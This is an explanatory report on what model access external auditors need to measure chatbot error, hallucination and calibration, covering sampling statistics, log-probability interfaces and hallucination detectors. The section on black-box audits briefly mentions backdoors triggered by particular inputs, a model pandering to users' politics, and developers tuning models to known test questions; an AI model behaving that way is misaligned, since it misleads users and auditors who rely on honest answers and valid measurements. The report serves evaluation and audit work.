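# What level of model access external auditors need to measure unreliability

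## What is being measured, and what do the levels of access mean?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false. To find out how often, companies, customers and regulators can turn to external auditors, people outside the developer who test a model against stated criteria. How much an auditor can establish depends partly on their access to the model. Some auditors can only send questions and read the replies, as any customer can. Others also see the probabilities that the model computed for each piece of text, or work directly with the numbers inside it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, write that the access an auditor gets is shaped by the developer's trade secrets, security and privacy, and by the auditor's limited budget and expertise.

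An external auditor might have to certify a figure like the one advertised by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical notes for hospitals. Pieces claimed a "severe hallucination rate" below one per 100,000. Texas alleged that the company's accuracy claims were false or misleading, and the state's attorney general announced a settlement in September 2024. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that for five years the company must define any such metric in its advertising and disclose how it calculated the figure, unless an independent third-party auditor's findings support the claim. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, Healthcare Dive reported.

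Suppose an auditor takes on that job for a closed chatbot, which outsiders can query but not inspect. The client wants a single number for how often the chatbot gives false answers, but "unreliability" covers at least four different quantities.

### Four measurements

The simplest measure of unreliability is an average, the error rate, which is the share of a model's answers to a stated set of questions that are wrong. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports one from a test of seven AI services before the American midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. The researchers used only the answers and the sources cited in them, without access to the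 inside of any model. As these two figures show, a stricter definition of what counts can cut a rate by more than half, so the definition of "severe" in the Pieces claim matters.

A hospital that already uses the software, by contrast, needs to know which of today's notes are wrong. For this it needs a detector, a method that scores each answer by how likely it is to be wrong. Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random wrong answer as riskier than a random correct one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones in pairs, it does not measure how often the model is wrong. A detector can have an AUROC of 0.9 whether the model gets 1% of its answers wrong or 50%.

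Calibration is the match between a model's stated or computed confidence and how often its answers are correct. Of the answers given with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. A model's confidence can be well calibrated but useless for detecting errors, or the reverse. If a model attaches 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence can't help an auditor find the errors because every answer has the same score. If a model instead attaches 99% to each correct answer and 98% to each wrong one, its confidence separates them perfectly (an AUROC of 1), but its calibration is very poor. Calibration matters to an auditor because the average confidence of a well-calibrated model gives its accuracy without an answer key, though the auditor needs an answer key to check that the model is well calibrated.

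The Pieces claim concerns the probability of rare failures. If severe errors occur once per 100,000 notes, as claimed, an auditor who checks 1,000 notes has a 99% chance of finding none. If they occur ten times as often, the chance of finding none is still about 90%. An auditor could estimate Gardner's 13.9% quite well from a sample of this size, but could hardly use it to distinguish a true claim about rare failures from a false one.

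### Errors, hallucinations and abstentions

Pieces advertised a hallucination rate, and hallucinations overlap with errors but are not the same thing. *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), defines an error as output that conflicts with the facts, and a hallucination as output that lacks support in the text the model received (an intrinsic hallucination) or in the knowledge it should have from training (an extrinsic one). In one of the paper's examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By the end of 2024 that answer was an error, but it is not a hallucination because the training data supports it. In another, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. If the model replies "Paris", the answer is factually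 correct but is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

Anyone with the source text can check a summary for intrinsic hallucinations. For software like Pieces', the source text is the patient records. Extrinsic hallucinations are defined relative to the training data, which outside auditors seldom see. Bang and colleagues worked around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assumed most advanced models had trained on. They also asked about invented things, such as a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore, so that any detail in the reply had to be fabricated. Measuring a plain error rate requires a trustworthy answer key but nothing from the developer.

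The hallucination rate also depends on how abstentions are counted. These are responses in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. If a chatbot answers 20 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on the other 60, its hallucination rate is 20% over all questions and 50% over the questions it answered. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, instead divides the wrong answers by all responses that are not fully correct, which gives 20 out of 80, or 25%.

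The choice can reverse a ranking. Bang and colleagues tested 13 models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o (both from 2024), on 5,000 short questions each. The first two rows below are their results, and the other two are calculated from them.

| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 56.7% | 4.1% |
| Wrong, as a share of answered questions | 56.2% | 45.2% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 24.4% | 43.3% |
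| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 30.1% | 91.3% |

Claude 3 Sonnet looks worse than GPT-4o in the second row and much better in the two below it. All the rows are correct, but the second matters to a user who asks one question and gets an answer, while the third matters to someone counting the falsehoods a service spreads. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports a similar pair. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the reference description in 38.8% of cases, but Llama hallucinated in 30% and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama abstained more often.

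An auditor who publishes only accuracy also creates a bad incentive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations persist partly because most evaluations reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. Publishing only an error rate creates the opposite problem, because a model that declines every question never errs. In Gardner's data, 32% of the Spanish-language voting questions ended in a refusal, an error message or no answer, against 14% of the same questions in English, so an error rate over all questions could make the Spanish service look better than it is. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports both how many questions a model answers and its risk of error on those questions. In the rest of this report, an error rate needs an abstention rate beside it.

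### From question to answer

The levels of access correspond to points along the path by which a model produces its text. The software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then turns the tokens into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that training has fixed, and the activations are the intermediate results for this question. The final result is one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. Mistral-Small-3.1, one of the models used in the experiments in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025), has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens.

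A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A token with logit $l_i$ receives

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_m e^{l_m/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the temperature, controls how evenly the probability spreads. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next.

Interfaces usually report the logarithm of each token's probability, called the log-probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 make an answer with a probability of 0.36. This is the probability that the model produces those exact words, not the probability that they are true. A correct answer that the model could have phrased in ten ways may have a low probability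 in any one phrasing.

Gradients measure how much a small change in each weight or input would affect a chosen result. Computing them requires running the model's calculation backwards, a step that isn't needed to generate an answer. Developers use gradients to train models, and attackers use them to search for inputs that make a model fail.

With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees only the text that comes back. With log-probability access, the auditor also sees the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to candidate tokens, usually only some of them. Moslonka and colleagues reported that OpenAI's interface then gave these values for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. With weight-level access, the auditor can also read the weights or run analyses on activations and gradients, whether the model is on the auditor's machines or the developer's. Outside-the-box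 access covers information about the model and its use, such as documentation, training data, usage records and internal test results.

Unlike the forms of access above, which only let an auditor read information from the model, write access lets the auditor change it, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) includes fine-tuning in its definition of white-box access, but a developer can allow fine-tuning without sharing the model's weights. OpenAI, as the paper mentions, let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an interface, and those customers never received the weights. Fine-tuning produces a different model, so an error rate measured afterward is no longer that of the product under audit.

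### Why the usual labels mislead

Most of the literature labels levels of access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but authors define these labels differently and disagree most about log-probabilities. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 16 hallucination detectors, classes methods that use token probabilities as grey-box and reserves white-box for methods that need activations or other internal signals. Cen and Alur also count log-probabilities as grey-box. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) classes any method that needs logits as white-box. Moslonka and colleagues use "Black-Box LLMs" in the title of their paper, although their method needs log-probabilities, because they define a black box as a closed model behind an interface that reveals a few log-probabilities.

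"Grey-box" also has other meanings. For Casper and colleagues, grey-box access can include activations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, write about investigations after an incident and use "grey-box" to mean the serving logs, system prompts and tool-call records that a company holds when it deploys someone else's model. Their white-box category includes the training data, which Casper and colleagues class as outside-the-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that the terms are "a coarse procedural shorthand".

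Because of this confusion, an auditor whose contract promises grey-box access could receive token probabilities, activations, or a folder of server logs. A regulator who reads that a black-box detector works well cannot tell from the label whether it would work on text alone. Two recent proposals number their tiers instead, as AL1 to AL3 and AAL-1 to AAL-4. This report uses "log-probability access" and "weight-level access", as defined above, because they name what the auditor gets, and it always uses "black-box" to mean text only.

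### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a model cannot audit it rigorously. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so testers rely on hunches about which ones matter, and they miss failures that ordinary test sets do not trigger, such as backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off). Casper and colleagues say deeper access helps in three main ways. First, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that break the model instead of finding them by chance. Second, interpretability, the study of what activations represent, can provide evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is a model that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against pandering than any number of even-handed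 replies. Third, fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

This argument is persuasive for dangerous capabilities and hidden flaws, but its implications for error rates are less clear. Attacks and fine-tuning show whether a model can fail, or what it could do after someone modified it. An error rate measures how often the unmodified model fails on the questions people ask it, and finding one disastrous input in a billion barely changes that rate. Casper and colleagues' own summary of techniques lists test sets among those that black-box access allows.

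Casper and colleagues' argument relies heavily on the premise that a finite number of queries to a black-box system can guarantee nothing "without additional assumptions". This is true, but random sampling supplies such an assumption. If the auditor draws questions at random from the population of interest, ordinary statistics can put limits on the average error rate, however opaque the model. It can't put useful limits on the worst case, which is what Casper and colleagues mostly have in mind.

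Some of their objections also apply to measuring error rates. A developer who knows the test questions can tune the model to them without fixing anything else. Test questions may have leaked into the training data. The auditor may also credit the model with the effects of an input or output filter. Each of these problems can make a measured error rate misleading, but the remedies are mostly secret questions and outside-the-box information about data and deployment. Reading the weights would not obviously help. Weight-level access looks more promising for detection, since Casper and colleagues cite evidence that some networks represent something like truth along particular directions in their activations.

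Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit, partly because evidence from a system's own outputs is certainly evidence about that system, but they accept that it will not always be enough. How much more an auditor needs depends on the hypothesis being tested. Once the parties have fixed the claim, the presumption and the tolerable rate of false alarms, the required evidence can be worked out statistically. On that view, knowing that the system is a closed chatbot doesn't settle what access the auditor needs. Testing a claim that at most 5% of answers are wrong takes hundreds or thousands of random questions and a good answer key. If the claim is one severe hallucination per 100,000, testing it may take more text than anyone can feasibly check, and an auditor then has the most reason to ask for more than text.

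## How precise is an error rate estimated from text alone, and what do log-probabilities add?

Suppose a developer says that its chatbot gets 10% of questions wrong, and an auditor with black-box access wants to check. The auditor draws 1,000 questions at random, grades the replies against an answer key and finds 100 wrong. The true rate could still be somewhat higher or lower, because a different 1,000 questions could have produced a different count.

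To find the likely size of that difference, give each answer a score of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the true error rate is p, the average score is p. Squaring a 0 or a 1 leaves it unchanged, so the variance of a single score is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

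For 1,000 questions and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points. The average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve (the central limit theorem), and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The auditor can therefore report 10% plus or minus 1.9 points. This range, 8.1% to 11.9%, is a 95% confidence interval. If auditors repeated the exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions.

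The formula uses only the error rate and the number of questions, so an auditor who could read every weight in the model would get the same interval from the same 1,000 graded answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) builds on this formula by treating test questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. A later section covers whether that population resembles what people really ask. The formula assumes that the questions are independent and numerous enough, and real audits often break one or both assumptions.

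### Questions that come in groups

An auditor of hospital software might write ten questions about each of 100 patient records. If one record is confusing, the software may fail on most of its ten questions, so those ten answers carry less information than ten answers about different patients. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

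$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group. If ρ is 0.3 in the hospital audit, the design effect is 3.7. The margin grows from 1.9 to 3.6 points, and the 1,000 questions give about as much precision as 270 independent ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much precision is lost when test problems share templates, using a small open model's scores on school mathematics problems. Each template produces the same problem with different details. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval was about as wide as with 100, but it contained the true score in only 51% of draws.

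Correlation between items reduces precision less on other material. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Because the effect varies, an auditor can't apply a standard correction and has to estimate the correlation from data.

When a test has many groups, the auditor can do this after the fact. Miller recommends the clustered standard error:

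$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{k \in g} d_k\Big)^2}$$

In the formula, d is a score minus the overall average, and these differences are summed within each group g before squaring. If answers in a group tend to be wrong together, the differences add up and the standard error rises. If the answers are unrelated, the differences mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. On three benchmarks that Miller checked with Anthropic's models, the corrected standard error was 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the ordinary one. The largest ratio came from DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

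This correction is unreliable with only a few groups, because a sample from two software projects contains almost no information about how projects differ. When Qiu built intervals by resampling whole projects, a closely related method, nominal 95% intervals from two projects contained the true score only 53% of the time. Earlier results from other systems can supply the missing information. Qiu used the published scores of ten other systems to predict how much concentrating the tasks would widen the spread for a typical new system. The prediction was within 3% of the measured value for tests with two or more projects. An auditor can get such scores without access to the audited model.

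### Small test sets

Expert-written questions are expensive, so specialised tests often contain only tens or hundreds of them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests with a known true accuracy and checked how often each kind of interval contained it. At 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, replies that at this size the errors matter only in the tails. A shortfall of 2.5 points would indeed rarely change an audit's conclusion.

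The ordinary interval fails much more badly near 0% and 100%, where a reliable product should score. If a model answers all 50 questions correctly, the estimated error rate p is 0, the standard error is 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model never makes errors. With three errors in 100 questions, the interval extends below zero.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which take a line or two of code. For no errors in 50 questions, the Wilson interval is 0% to 7.1%, and the Bayesian one has nearly the same upper end. For three errors in 100, the Wilson interval is 1.0% to 8.5%. For 100 errors in 1,000, it is 8.3% to 12.0%, almost the same as the ordinary interval, so an auditor loses nothing by using it at every sample size. If the questions come in groups, the Wilson interval is too narrow, like the ordinary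 one. Of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues tested, only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

### Data noise and prediction noise

A chatbot may answer the same question correctly in the morning and wrongly in the afternoon, because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Wang calls the resulting variation prediction noise, and calls the variation from the choice of questions data noise. If x is the probability that the model answers a given question wrongly, the variance of the estimated error rate has a part for each:

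$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(x)}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}_{\text{prediction noise}}\Big)$$

The two parts add up to the p(1 − p) in the first formula, so the 1.9-point margin already includes both. An auditor can reduce the prediction noise by asking each question K times and averaging, which divides the second term by K but leaves the first term, the data noise, unchanged. Data noise does not matter if the client cares only about a fixed list of questions, such as a published driving test.

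Miller works through a case in which question difficulty is uniformly distributed: the chance of a wrong answer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The data noise term is then 1/12, and the prediction noise term is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With K answers per question, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{6K}\right) = \frac{1}{4n}\cdot\frac{1 + 2/K}{3}$$

and 1/(4n) is the variance with a single answer per question. The last column below applies the formula to 1,000 questions.

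| Answers per question | Variance removed | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | ±3.1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | ±2.5 |
| 4 | 1/2 | ±2.2 |
| 6 | 5/9 | ±2.1 |
| 20 | 19/30 | ±1.9 |
| No limit | 2/3 | ±1.8 |

Most of the gain in precision comes from the first few repeats of each question. The auditor has to average the answers to each question before computing the standard error. Treating 20 answers to each of 1,000 questions as 20,000 independent results would give a margin of 0.7 points, which is far too narrow.

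An auditor who had 20,000 different questions, each with a reliable answer key, could ask each one once and justifiably claim that margin of 0.7 points. Repeating questions is worthwhile when good questions are scarcer than queries. This is common in audits, where an expert may spend an hour on a question that the model answers for a few cents. Repeated answers are easy to grade when they are letters or numbers, but a person may have to read each free-text answer.

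### Replacing the sampled answer with its probability

With log-probability access, the auditor can reach the bottom row of the table with one query per question. Miller describes the method for multiple-choice questions that the model answers with its first token. Suppose the correct answer is B, and the interface reports a log-probability of −0.357 for B, which is a probability of 0.70. An auditor who sees only text would record 0 if the software picked B and 1 if it picked another letter. With the log-probability, the auditor records the chance of an error, 0.30. The average of these scores over all questions estimates the same error rate as graded answers do, but without prediction noise, because the scores don't depend on a random pick.

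In the example of uniform difficulty, this next-token scoring removes two-thirds of the variance with one query per question. Asking each question 20 times without log-probabilities leaves a variance only 10% higher, with a margin of error of 1.9 points instead of 1.8. Log-probabilities therefore save the auditor 19 of every 20 queries, but an auditor without them can still measure the same rate by running the extra queries.

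The method needs the correct token to be among those the interface returns. If the interface returns the 20 most likely tokens and the correct one, B, is missing, the auditor knows only that B's probability is below 5%, since 20 other tokens are at least as likely, but that is enough for most purposes. The auditor also has to add up the probabilities of variants of the same answer, because many vocabularies contain separate tokens for B with and without a space before it.

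Next-token scoring fails when the model writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before it answers, because the probability of the final letter depends on the steps before it. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to B in 70% of attempts and to C in the rest, and the model is almost certain of its letter by the end of each attempt. Its true chance of answering B is 0.70, but the log-probability of B at the end of any single attempt converts to a probability close to 1 or 0. Reading it removes almost no noise, because the randomness lies in the reasoning, so the auditor still has to resample many chains of thought. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper for a wider audience, recommends resampling for tests that use a chain of thought and next-token probabilities for tests that don't.

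Free-text answers cause a different problem, because the probability of a correct answer is split among all its possible wordings. A long answer has too many wordings for the auditor to list them and add up their probabilities. The auditor can estimate the total by sampling answers and grading them, which requires only text. The election test described earlier, with its written answers and cited sources, involves free text, as do the clinical notes that Pieces drafts.

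Miller advises against removing prediction noise by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely token. In one true-or-false example, the model's probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if that probability was 0.51 and always gets it wrong if it was 0.49. This removes the prediction noise but triples the data noise from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total stays the same. Average accuracy can also change. If the probability instead ranges evenly from 1/3 to 1, accuracy is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero, so an auditor testing at zero would understate the error rate that users experience.

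Other sources of variation remain even when the temperature is fixed. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of statistical practice, lists differences in hardware, in an AI agent's environment and in the evaluation procedure.

### How large is prediction noise in practice?

Wang measured both kinds of noise using millions of graded answers and found that prediction noise is usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, each model answered each problem about 1,000 times, and the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two models during training that had started from the same saved version, and the standard error from data noise was about one-sixth of that from prediction noise.

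These figures concern the difference between two models on the same questions, so they don't apply to an audit of a single model. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, and Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading models. Pairing the scores, by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question, cancels much of the data noise but leaves the prediction noise of both models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference falls from 12 points to 8 with paired scores, and to between 2 and 4 with paired scores and many repeats. An auditor would see similar gains when checking a developer's claim that an update made fewer errors than the previous version.

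With only one model, there is nothing to subtract, so the data noise remains. Wang's work still allows a rough estimate of how the total variance splits between data noise and prediction noise. He found that the distribution Beta(p, 1 − p), where p is the model's average accuracy, fits the way accuracy varies between questions. In this distribution, the model gets most questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The variance of the distribution is the data noise, and it equals p(1 − p)/2, which is half of the total. Prediction noise makes up the other half.

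Based on Wang's curve, removing all prediction noise would cut the margin of error on 1,000 questions from 1.9 points to 1.3 for the chatbot with a 10% error rate. Doubling the number of questions would have the same effect. This suggests a smaller benefit than Miller's example, in which the model could answer an unusually large share of questions correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another.

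The split between prediction noise and data noise also depends on settings such as temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found that prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total was about the same. An auditor can measure the split for a particular product by asking a few hundred questions several times each, which again requires only the text of the answers.

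### Measuring calibration

Log-probabilities have a stronger claim to usefulness in measuring calibration, because they supply a confidence score for every answer. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The auditor sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{confidence}_b - \mathrm{accuracy}_b\,\big|$$

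Suppose 600 answers have an average confidence of 95% and 90% of them are correct, while another 400 have an average confidence of 65% and half are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.09. Each group's accuracy has sampling error, about plus or minus 5 points for the group of 400. Because ECE adds up absolute differences, these errors don't cancel, and a small sample makes a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Measuring calibration therefore takes more graded questions than measuring a single error rate, whatever the source of the confidence scores.

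With text alone, the auditor can ask the model to state its confidence, or ask the question repeatedly and count how often the same answer comes back. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that token probability is the only signal that exists without such prompting. The paper adds that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so the signals aren't interchangeable. Chatbot users see the model's statements, so an audit of whether they can trust "I'm 90% sure" has to measure those statements rather than log-probabilities. Token probabilities matter when software uses them, for example to pass uncertain answers to a human.

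Research on which signal is better calibrated has reached conflicting conclusions, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found a reason. They asked five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for a best guess and the probability that it was correct, on four sets of questions. They then kept each answer fixed and computed its token score, the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, after different prompts. (Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have a token score of 0.71.) The averages were:

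| Confidence score | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than the token score read after the bare question, but a lower AUROC than the token score read after the original prompt, although the answers are identical. The token score's two ECE figures are almost equal, but the miscalibration runs in opposite directions. After the bare question, the average token score was 0.149, and the models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the original prompt, the average was 0.732, and they looked overconfident in all 20. Results for four larger models, of up to 72 billion parameters, also shifted with the prompt. A calibration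 figure from log-probabilities is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor publishes the exact prompt.

An auditor who reads log-probabilities alongside a reply gets the token score in the context that produced the answer, where it better separates right answers from wrong ones. Even there, its lead over stated confidence was modest, and the lead shrank to 0.019 when Kim and Kang read the score after an instruction that asked only for a short guess. Stated confidence, however, barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones when the researchers supplied the answers for the models to rate.

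The difference in calibration between stated confidence and token probability also depends on language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares the two for seven models on multiple-choice questions in African languages and in English. In English they were about equally well calibrated. In the African languages, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.561 and token probability 0.429, and stated confidence was worse for six of the seven models. Both errors are very large, so an auditor with either signal would find the main problem, which is that the models' confidence is far from their accuracy. On a second test, of whether one sentence follows from another, the gap between the signals was small.

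One problem with stated confidence is that models use only a few round values, so many answers share the same score. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), whose experiments include the open model Qwen3-32B, reports that stated confidence performed worse under a stricter evaluation while token log-probabilities held steady. It proposes combining the two by reading the probabilities of the digits in the stated number.

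*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a similar method on models that reason before answering. The method takes the midpoint of the range for each possible first decimal of the model's confidence, and averages the midpoints weighted by the digits' probabilities. If the model gives probabilities of 0.6 to the digit 9, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 5, the result is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.88. This result varies smoothly instead of jumping between digits. An auditor with only text could approximate it by asking for the confidence many times, so here too log-probabilities mainly reduce the number of queries needed.

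In the same paper, a training method called CalibSFT reduced the ECE of confidence based on repeated answers from 30.5% to 18.2% on questions unlike those used in training. Because an update can change calibration this much, an auditor would have to measure it again after each one.

### Which interfaces return log-probabilities today?

The benefits above depend on an interface that returns log-probabilities, which OpenAI has withdrawn from its strongest models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells customers to remove log-probability requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which switches off the hidden chain of thought. Only some GPT-6 models accept that setting.

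| OpenAI models | Reasoning can be off | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No | No, if the same rule applies |

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms in its entry for 3 September that GPT-6 Astra does not support log-probabilities or a custom temperature. The last row of the table is an inference. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models states that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject the "none" setting, the only one in which the GPT-6 rule would allow log-probabilities. The interface also does not show the text of the reasoning, so an auditor can't see the steps that led to an answer.

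OpenAI previously returned log-probabilities for up to the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Customers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested whether the GPT-5 series still did. In one test with reasoning off, GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced server errors when asked for more than one. In a later test, GPT-5.4 returned 20, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed. An auditor who plans to rely on log-probabilities should first test the exact model and settings, and have a text-only method as a backup.

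Google's interface for requests in OpenAI's format does not yet support log-probabilities for Gemini models, according to an undated reply to Jiri_Podivin in the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*. The reply does not cover Google's own request format, and Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each set their own rules on log-probabilities. An auditor can compute the probability of every token in the vocabulary for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

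Providers have security reasons for these limits, which a later section explains. Because of the limits, an auditor can use next-token scoring on OpenAI's models only with reasoning turned off. If a product reasons before it answers, an error rate measured that way describes a configuration its users never encounter. The auditor then has to grade the text of the product's answers, and ask each question several times if good questions are scarce.

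## Does deeper access make individual hallucinations easier to detect?

Text alone is enough to estimate an error rate, but deeper access may be more useful for identifying which individual answers are wrong. In a comparison on four open-weight models, the best detector that used activations had an AUROC 0.06 to 0.13 higher than the best that used only text. This gap probably overstates the benefit of access alone, because the leading activation detectors were trained on answers labeled right or wrong and the text detectors were not.

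### Detectors that need only text

Asking the model to state its confidence takes the least compute of any detection method, and a low number signals a possible hallucination. How well this works depends on the wording of the request. In a variant called verbalized probability distribution, the model lists several candidate answers plus "none of the above" and divides its confidence among them, for example 60% for Paris, 25% for Lyon and 15% for none of the above. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) suggests that this helps because the model has to compare alternatives instead of rating a single answer.

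SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, uses agreement between repeated answers. The idea is that a model that has learned a fact well will repeat it, while a model that is guessing will give different details each time. The auditor saves the chatbot's reply, asks the same question several more times and splits the saved reply into sentences. A second, smaller model then compares each sentence with each new reply. This smaller model does natural language inference, which means judging whether one text supports or contradicts another. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the score is

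$$\text{score} = \max_j \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{reply } k \text{ contradicts sentence } j)$$

Suppose the saved reply is "The bridge opened in 1931. It has two towers." Of five new replies, two repeat the date and three give other years. The smaller model estimates the probabilities of contradiction for the first sentence as 0.02, 0.03, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.95, which average 0.58. All five replies mention two towers, so the second sentence averages about 0.02. The reply's score is the highest sentence average, here 0.58, so one doubtful sentence is enough to flag a long reply.

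### Detectors that use log-probabilities

With log-probabilities, an auditor can score an answer by how probable its words were. The total probability falls as an answer gets longer, so many detectors average over the tokens. The usual measure is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the token score from the previous section:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big)$$

Here T is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the probability of token t. The earlier three-token example, with a token score of 0.71, has a perplexity of 1.41. If every token had a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1. Higher values suggest more risk.

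Moslonka and colleagues also use the tokens the model could have picked but didn't. At each position they compute the entropy of the 15 most likely tokens, $-\sum p \log_2 p$, and average it over the whole answer. A position where the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens contributes 1 bit, and one where a single token has almost all the probability contributes almost nothing. Performance levelled off at about 8 to 10 tokens per position, so an auditor gains little from a longer list. Each value an interface reveals also adds a security risk (covered in a later section). The method raises false alarms when the model is uncertain about phrasing rather than facts, especially at the start of an answer.

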